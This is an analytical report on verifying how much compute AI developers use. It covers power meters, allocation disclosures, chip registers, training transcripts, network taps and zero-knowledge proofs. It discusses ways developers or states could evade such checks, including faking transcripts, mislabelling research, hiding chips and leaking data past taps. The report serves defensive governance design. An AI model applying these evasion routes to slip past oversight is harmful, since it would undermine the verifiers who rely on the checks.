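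Estimating operations from power is harder, because the energy an operation needs varies between programs. It also depends on clock speed and temperature, and slightly on the numbers being multiplied. When Meta trained Llama 3, it noticed that its cluster's speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Baker and colleagues think a verifier might keep the errors small for a given type of program, but the developer would then have to prove which type it had run.

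Deciding where to put the meters also involves a trade-off. A few ordinary electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, but their readings would include the cooling, the network and the other processors. Metering each chip separately would avoid this, but would mean adding a part between each of thousands of chips and its power supply. In either case, inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. They could also check whether the cooling equipment and the heat leaving the building are consistent with the readings.

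Chips already report their own temperature, clock speed, power and memory use, and reading these signals adds almost no overhead. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier that detects training from readings taken once a second. It was right 98.2% of the time across several kinds of hardware when operators did not try to mislead it. If the same error rate held for 10,000 chips that were all serving customers, the classifier would mislabel about 180 of them as training.

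The operator's software supplies these signals, so a dishonest operator could alter them or replay last month's. Readings from probes that pick up a chip's electromagnetic emissions from outside would be harder to fake, but they can also reveal details of the model's design that the developer wants to keep secret.

The operator could also alter training to make it look like ordinary use of a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a government might accept 20% slower training to do this. It suggests that an inspector read the code once while measuring the chips' power use, to record the pattern a permitted program produces. After that, the inspector would need only the power readings, and would investigate if they moved too far from that pattern.

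Researchers will need many labelled examples before they know how well these checks work. Commercial developers with large runs seldom publish such data, and academics who could publish it have few chips. Publicly funded clusters could supply the examples. Switzerland's Alps, for instance, has more than 10,000 of NVIDIA's GH200 chips and trains the open Apertus models. Publishing its readings would give verifiers a baseline for honest work, but wouldn't help them check companies with something to hide, which would be unlikely to volunteer.

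### Disclosing how a company divides its compute

In November 2026, several researchers proposed a broader record that covers everything a company's chips do instead of one training run at a time. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that AI companies should regularly report how they divide their compute and let outside auditors check the reports. The purpose is pacing, Lifland's term for delaying the development of more capable AI. A company could promise to use less compute for research that makes its models more capable, and the audited reports would give its competitors some evidence that it had kept the promise.

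Lifland divides the audit into two checks, much as Baker and colleagues do. Auditors have to confirm that the compute they can see is allocated as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. Lifland thinks almost any rule to slow AI development depends on both checks, because a company could otherwise obey the rule on the chips it shows to auditors and break it on others. It could even do the forbidden research with another company's publicly available model, so its own records would show nothing.

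Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how this might work:

1. The company logs every job in GPU-hours, with the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research, the log also points to the code and data. For customers' requests, it includes the model, the number of tokens and whether the text will feed into training.
2. Staff and AI systems classify each job according to whether it helps to make AI more capable. They convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimate how much compute was idle.
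3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its estimated error and a description of some randomly chosen projects.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

In their example, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. Another 2% serves customers but produces text that the company later trains on, so it counts toward capabilities and brings that total to 66%. Monitoring for misuse takes 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle.

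Such a log would help with some attribution problems because it connects each job to its purpose. Jobs whose purpose changes later would still be difficult to attribute, because staff would have to correct the earlier entry.

#### Classifying the jobs

A company has the most room to mislead when it classifies its work. Safety research can also make a model more useful, and Dean and Larsen would count anything with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improved safety. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also prefer to count too much rather than too little, because a company under pressure would relabel its work to fit any generous exception. They say the simplest rule, and the hardest to cheat, would be to count everything an AI company does. They propose exceptions mainly so that companies can use their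 remaining compute for safety and for giving outsiders access to models, and they would drop any exceptions that prove too hard to judge.

The European guidelines, by contrast, leave out failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models. Those exclusions make sense for measuring the compute used to make one model, but they would be a large loophole in a limit on research, because failed experiments are a normal part of making progress.

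Random samples offer some protection against false labels. Dean and Larsen suggest describing, for example, 30 projects outside capabilities research, sampled in proportion to the compute they use. The sample would have about a 96% chance of including a mislabelled project that accounted for 10% of that compute, and about a 26% chance if the project accounted for 1%. The auditor would still have to recognise that the project's description was misleading.

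If the limit is counted in GPU-hours, a company can also get around it by running capabilities research at higher utilisation than its other work. Suppose the research uses only 15% of the company's GPU-hours, but runs at 60% utilisation while everything else runs at 20%. The research then accounts for 35% of the operations. Converting to H100-equivalents corrects for differences in chip type, but not in utilisation.

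#### A 6% error on 500,000 chips

Dean and Larsen think a determined company could defeat this basic procedure, but they argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company tries hard to cheat. That figure is a target for a system that, as of early December 2026, nobody seems to have built at a major developer.

An error of 6% would weaken a limit on research but not make it meaningless. Larsen and Dean (2026), who posted the proposal under the same title a day later, roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. If the 6% is a share of the company's whole compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21% for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal and published it quickly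 because they consider the matter urgent.

The same 6% is much too large for checking a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For a company with 500,000 chips, 6% is 30,000 chips. At 4.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, they would do 1.35 × 10^19 FLOP every second and reach 10^25 in about nine days. The whole fleet would reach it in 12 hours.

Longer reporting periods also require more accuracy. In two weeks the fleet could do 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so auditors would need an error below 3.7% to notice a missing 10^25 FLOP. Over a year, they would need an error below about 0.14%. This is the same problem as at the plutonium plant, and it gets worse as companies buy more chips. An allocation disclosure could therefore support a limit on how a large company divides its compute, but it couldn't show that the company had trained no undeclared model above the European threshold.

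The idle share needs checking too. In Dean and Larsen's example, it is 7% of 500,000 chips, or 35,000, which is more than the whole 6% error. The idle share is one of the easier entries to verify, because a power meter on each server would show whether the chips were idle.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements have legal consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures or dedicated regulation as soon as possible. They expect the risk of liability to make chief executives check their companies' figures more carefully, which seems plausible. The proposal resembles the Belgian seller's duty to hand over a certificate, except that the seller doesn't write the certificate.

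### Chips that nobody has declared

All these comparisons start from a list of chips, so a chip missing from the list is also missing from the capacity, the declared uses and the remainder. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company should have. Epoch AI (2026) does this for the largest owners of NVIDIA chips, using NVIDIA's disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending figures. But it assigns Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group, because it has no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. Such estimates can show that a declaration is far too low, but a 10% error for a company with 500,000 chips could leave 50,000 missing chips unnoticed.

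Smuggled chips are harder still to estimate. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers had probably taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. A single cluster of 140,000 chips that performed like the H100 in the earlier examples would reach 10^25 FLOP in less than two days. Smugglers more likely deliver the chips in small batches to many buyers, which makes a single large run harder to organise but also makes the chips harder to find.

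*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, whereas an AI data centre may look like other industrial buildings in satellite pictures. Inspectors would record each chip's identity, count the chips at declared sites and use cameras and guarded exits to make sure none leave. According to the report, such counts are feasible in less than a year if governments allow the visits. Chips that prove their own location by responding to signals from several servers would take two to four years. A register started now would still depend on owners to declare the chips they already have.

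People may be a better source than instruments here. A large AI project involves hundreds of employees, and Baker and colleagues list many others who might notice a secret site, including builders, maintenance staff, suppliers and accountants. They suggest that all relevant staff regularly visit an office the verifier controls, each for the same length of time, so that an employer cannot tell who reported something. This needs no new technology, but a government could divide the work so that few people understood it, and choose those few for their loyalty.

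#### Small sites and old chips

Verifiers would probably exempt small sites to save effort, but developers could then use those sites for large runs. A site with 5,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in 51 days at the usual rate, and ten such sites working together could reach 10^26 in about the same time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests that even fairly small data centres may need monitoring under an international agreement.

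It proposes restricting the connections of chips that don't have meters. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. The network equipment would enforce the limit and cameras would show that nobody had rewired it, so inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

Suppose the outside link carries one megabyte a second. A group could send out 250,000 tokens of text a second, which is plenty for answering customers. But a full set of 16-bit updates for a model with 100 billion parameters is 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days to send. Compressing the updates a hundredfold would cut that to 33 minutes. If the group shared updates every 100 steps and each step took five seconds, it would train for about eight minutes and then wait 33. A method that could go 1,000 steps between exchanges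 would allow 83 minutes of training for the same wait, so the limit might have to become stricter as such methods improve. The limit would also interfere with legitimate services that send images or video.

#### Waiting for metered chips

Metered chips would eventually make some of these measures unnecessary, but the estimates Ansari cites for developing them and getting them into wide enough use add up to between five and a half and eight years. If work began at the start of 2027, the chips would be in wide enough use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

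Replacing older chips early would be quicker but very expensive. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped almost 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. At $30,000 each, replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and sales have grown rapidly since then. External power meters could cover existing chips sooner, but the count would be less certain.

If the world's total AI computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had a meter, unmetered chips would fall to about 6% of capacity after four years, even if nobody scrapped any. But if 2% of the unmetered chips failed each year, 82% would still work after ten years. A government that kept back only 40,000 unmetered H100s could use them to do 10^25 FLOP in just over six days.

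## Verifying a run by repeating or proving parts of it

Even with a complete list of chips, inspectors would need to know what the chips had done. They could ask the developer to commit to a detailed record of the training run by publishing the record's hash, so that they could detect any later change. They could then check randomly chosen pieces of the record, instead of reading a running total. If the checks convince them that the record is true, they can calculate the training compute from it with simple arithmetic.

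### Snapshots and transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a design of this kind with three parts:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware pauses its work and copies the model weights in its memory to the developer's storage. It keeps a hash of this snapshot where the developer can't change it.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved along the way.
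3. Governments track chips from the factory, and inspectors examine a random sample of them. For every snapshot hash they find, the developer must produce the transcript of a run that passed through those weights.

The snapshot times have to be random because a developer who knew them could load fake weights just beforehand. Each chip usually holds only part of a large model, but even that part can be billions of numbers, and a different run is very unlikely to produce the same ones.

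Shavit considers a developer with 100,000 H100s, each saving a snapshot about every ten days. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run within a month of its end if it had used twice that much compute. For a limit of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute used for GPT-3, about 24,000 inspections a year would be needed, because a smaller run can use fewer chips.

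Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original and require the developer to hand over its data and weights. Shavit therefore adapts proof of learning, in which the verifier loads one saved copy of the weights, repeats the next few training steps, and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. To protect the developer's secrets, the verifier would do this on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

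Researchers have found ways to fake transcripts that pass early versions of this test, and Shavit left a reliable version as an unsolved problem. One trick is to report a long run as several short ones and pass off the final weights of each as the random starting weights of the next. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to generate its starting weights from a short number and an agreed formula, so that the verifier can regenerate them.

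### How many checks are enough

If a share p of the recorded steps is false and the verifier repeats n steps chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false step is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of steps are false, a verifier who checks 300 steps at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one of them. The length of the run hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a million steps as for 100,000. If only 0.1% of steps are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and the verifier needs 3,000 checks for a 95% chance. The developer must commit to the record before learning which steps the verifier will pick.

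However, the share of false steps can be much smaller than the share of missing compute. If a developer trains for 150,000 steps and deletes the middle 50,000 from the transcript, a third of the compute is missing, but only one recorded step is false, the one where the weights jump across the gap. Three hundred random checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding that step. Snapshots taken during the run work far better, because a third of them would match nothing in the transcript. Twelve snapshots would have a 99% chance of exposing the gap.

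If the developer has saved the weights at every step, repeating 300 steps out of 100,000 takes only 0.3% of the run's compute. But one copy of a model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes, so 100,000 copies would need 81 million gigabytes. Saving the weights only every 100 steps reduces the storage a hundredfold. The developer would then have to repeat about 50 steps on average to reach each chosen step, so 300 checks would take about 15% of the run's compute.

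### Recording the network

A transcript is still the developer's own account. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes collecting separate evidence from the network, for use in an agreement between rival states:

1. Devices called network taps copy and hash the traffic entering and leaving groups of AI servers. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the developer stores the data.
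2. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The developer brings the matching data into a sealed facility inside the data centre.
3. Three small sets of computers, trusted respectively by the developer, the verifier and a third party, repeat the computation and compare results.
4. If they agree, a short answer in a format fixed beforehand leaves the facility.

This design doesn't require both sides to trust the same chip. Both do have to trust some optical parts, such as the splitters that duplicate a signal, but these are simple enough to inspect under a microscope. The system exists only as a draft. Cankaya wants it to work with existing AI chips, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

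The taps are better suited to monitoring a model's exchanges with customers than to monitoring training. Customers' questions and the model's answers pass through ordinary network links, while chips in a training run exchange results over much faster ones. To monitor training, the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or record samples from the fast links, and Cankaya leaves open whether sampling is practical.

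A state might also try to get data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below a few thousand bits per second is more realistic than stopping them completely. That may be enough, because at 1,000 bits per second, a 200-gigabyte set of updates for a 100-billion-parameter model would take 51 years to send, or six months if compressed a hundredfold.

Cankaya takes this approach in the belief that totals alone, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of compute used for training, would not stop a determined state from developing or using AI covertly. An agreement might allow only approved models, or ban the use of AI for fraud or weapons, and a run of 10^25 FLOP gives the same total whether or not the state obeys such rules. This is a good argument against relying on a counter to enforce rules about what models do. It is a weaker argument against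 using one to enforce a compute threshold, because that rule limits the total itself, although a state could still label forbidden training as permitted work.

### Why repeating a step may give a different answer

Re-running works best if the same calculation always gives the same result, but on AI chips it often doesn't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of circuits, and the order in which it combines them can vary between runs.

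Over a whole run these differences grow until two honest runs end with different weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) therefore argues that getting a different hash when repeating the training "proves nothing". This objection is weaker for short stretches. According to *SciCheck* (2026), a few steps from a committed starting point are repeatable apart from small rounding differences, so a verifier can accept a result that is close enough. But a tolerance may let a dishonest developer submit slightly altered results, and it doesn't work with hashes, which match only if the data is identical.

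The alternative is to make the arithmetic exactly repeatable. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model using a fixed order for every sum, so anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and get the same result to the last bit. The fixed order slows training somewhat, and the model is about 250 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. According to *OVIG* (2026), exact re-running is difficult to deploy in training that developers have optimised for speed.

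Running a trained model, called inference, is easier to repeat than training one. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya's own reply to the problem, shows that inference can be repeated exactly without slowing the chips down. The operator has to avoid a few operations whose order depends on timing, and record the type of chip, the weights, the software, how the model was split across chips, and how many requests the chips processed together.

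In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a kind of training record that requires less computation. Their software stores a signed fingerprint of the weights after every update and occasionally repeats an update to check it. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by 11%. Shavit expected developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. The practical version also relies on a disguised program on the developer's computer that the developer supposedly cannot alter. That may be adequate for checking claims in research papers, Liu and Sharma's main purpose, but it is a weak basis for verifying a treaty.

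### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they are different colours. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. Ana then tells him whether he did. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

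For training, the statement might be that the developer knows two sets of weights and some data that match published hashes, and that one training step on the data turns the first set of weights into the second. Software expresses the calculation as a very large number of small equations and produces a short file showing that they all hold. The verifier can check the file in milliseconds without seeing the weights or the data, so no sealed facility is needed.

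Producing the file is the slow part. Cankaya cites an earlier system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The chip could do the pass itself in about a third of a second at half its peak rate, so the proof took over 2,000 times as long. Training also needs a backward pass and an update to the weights. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Earlier systems also proved a whole-number version of the calculation, not the rounded arithmetic the chip had done.

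### A proposal for the largest runs

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued in June 2026 that developers could bring the cost down to a few per cent by proving only samples of the work. Their procedure combines proofs with commitments and network taps:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the settings, the dataset and the starting weights.
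2. The auditor picks some of the data at random. The developer runs one training step on it and proves that the step followed the settings.
3. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step, and taps hash the traffic between servers.
4. Once the developer can no longer change these hashes, the auditor picks steps and operations at random. The developer repeats them on its own chips and proves that the results are correct and match the hashes.

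Within each matrix multiplication, the proof covers 4,605 randomly chosen entries of the result. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10^-20.

The proofs can also carry a running total of compute:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t

Each proof shows that F(t) is still below a limit the developer declared at the start. For a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 100,000 equal steps, each step adds 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP. This odometer counts training steps and converts them to FLOP using a factor that comes from the model's declared design. The total would therefore not depend on the number format, and it could leave out recomputation, as the European rules do.

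A developer could try to understate its total by using a larger model, more steps or more data than it declared. A larger model would not match the hashed weights. Extra steps would produce more exchanges between servers than the record contains, and the same mismatch would expose the 50,000 deleted steps in the earlier example. If the developer trained on twice the declared data, seven random checks of the inputs would have a 99% chance of finding at least one from outside the committed dataset. If it used 10% more data, the same chance would require 49 checks.

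#### Costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the costs for a $100 million run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B:

| Item | Share of the training cost |
|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Proofs for about 10,600 checks of different sizes | 0.33%, or $326,000 |

Proving a full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training, so the plan includes proofs of only ten. A verifier who cared only about a compute threshold might need to spend just $15,000 to $25,000 on proofs.

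Most of these figures are projections. The overhead figure for repeatable arithmetic comes from measurements, but only on a 7-billion-parameter model and eight H100s. Some ways of dividing a larger model among chips would add more overhead until someone writes better software for them.

#### Assumptions and hardware errors

The word "possible" in the title overstates the evidence, because the paper presents a design, not a working system. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in the chip's own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this among 13 open problems. Their first target is a model with only a million parameters, and they say that failure there would mean redesigning the whole procedure. They hope to have a usable prototype in about three years, which would be sooner than most estimates for metered chips.

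The design covers only pre-training in a single data centre, for models that pass every token through all their parameters. It would need to be extended to cover mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning, and many of the most advanced models use both. The auditor also has to trust the network taps, which can't detect traffic between chips inside the same server.

Chips occasionally make mistakes without reporting them, which also complicates exact checks. The paper estimates 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of about 10 million GPU-hours. If the run had 100,000 steps and each error fell in a different one, 0.1% to 1% of an honest developer's steps would fail an exact check. A verifier who repeated 300 full steps would then have a 26% to 95% chance of finding at least one innocent mismatch. A verifier therefore can't treat one mismatch as proof of cheating, and a developer who did cheat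 could blame the hardware. Cankaya suggests that both sides agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, with the developer disclosing more at each stage.

### Compared with a counter

| Method | What the verifier learns | Main costs | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed counter on each chip | A total | New hardware and years of waiting | What the work was and which run it belonged to |
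| Re-running samples | Whether samples match the record, plus any agreed facts about the run | Storage, repeatable arithmetic and a guarded facility | Steps outside the sample and work outside the monitored network |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of samples | Hashes, the number of steps, declared limits and the model's approximate size | Perhaps 2% to 10% of the training cost, plus network taps | Steps outside the sample and, so far, several common kinds of training |

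A counter and a transcript would work well together. In the earlier example, where the counters showed 50% more work than the developer had declared, a checked transcript could confirm the declared run and show how much of the forward pass the software had repeated. The verifier would need the counter to detect the extra work and the transcript to tell how much of it was legitimate.

Confirming one run doesn't rule out another, either on the same chips at a different time or on other chips. Shavit's snapshots and Cankaya's taps help with other runs on the same chips because the developer has to explain whatever they record, including work it never declared. But Shavit would exempt some chips, since firmware can't easily tell training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. The guarantee also covers only chips the developer lets the verifier monitor. For all other chips, the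 verifier would still need compute accounting and a search for undeclared hardware. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that snapshots require.
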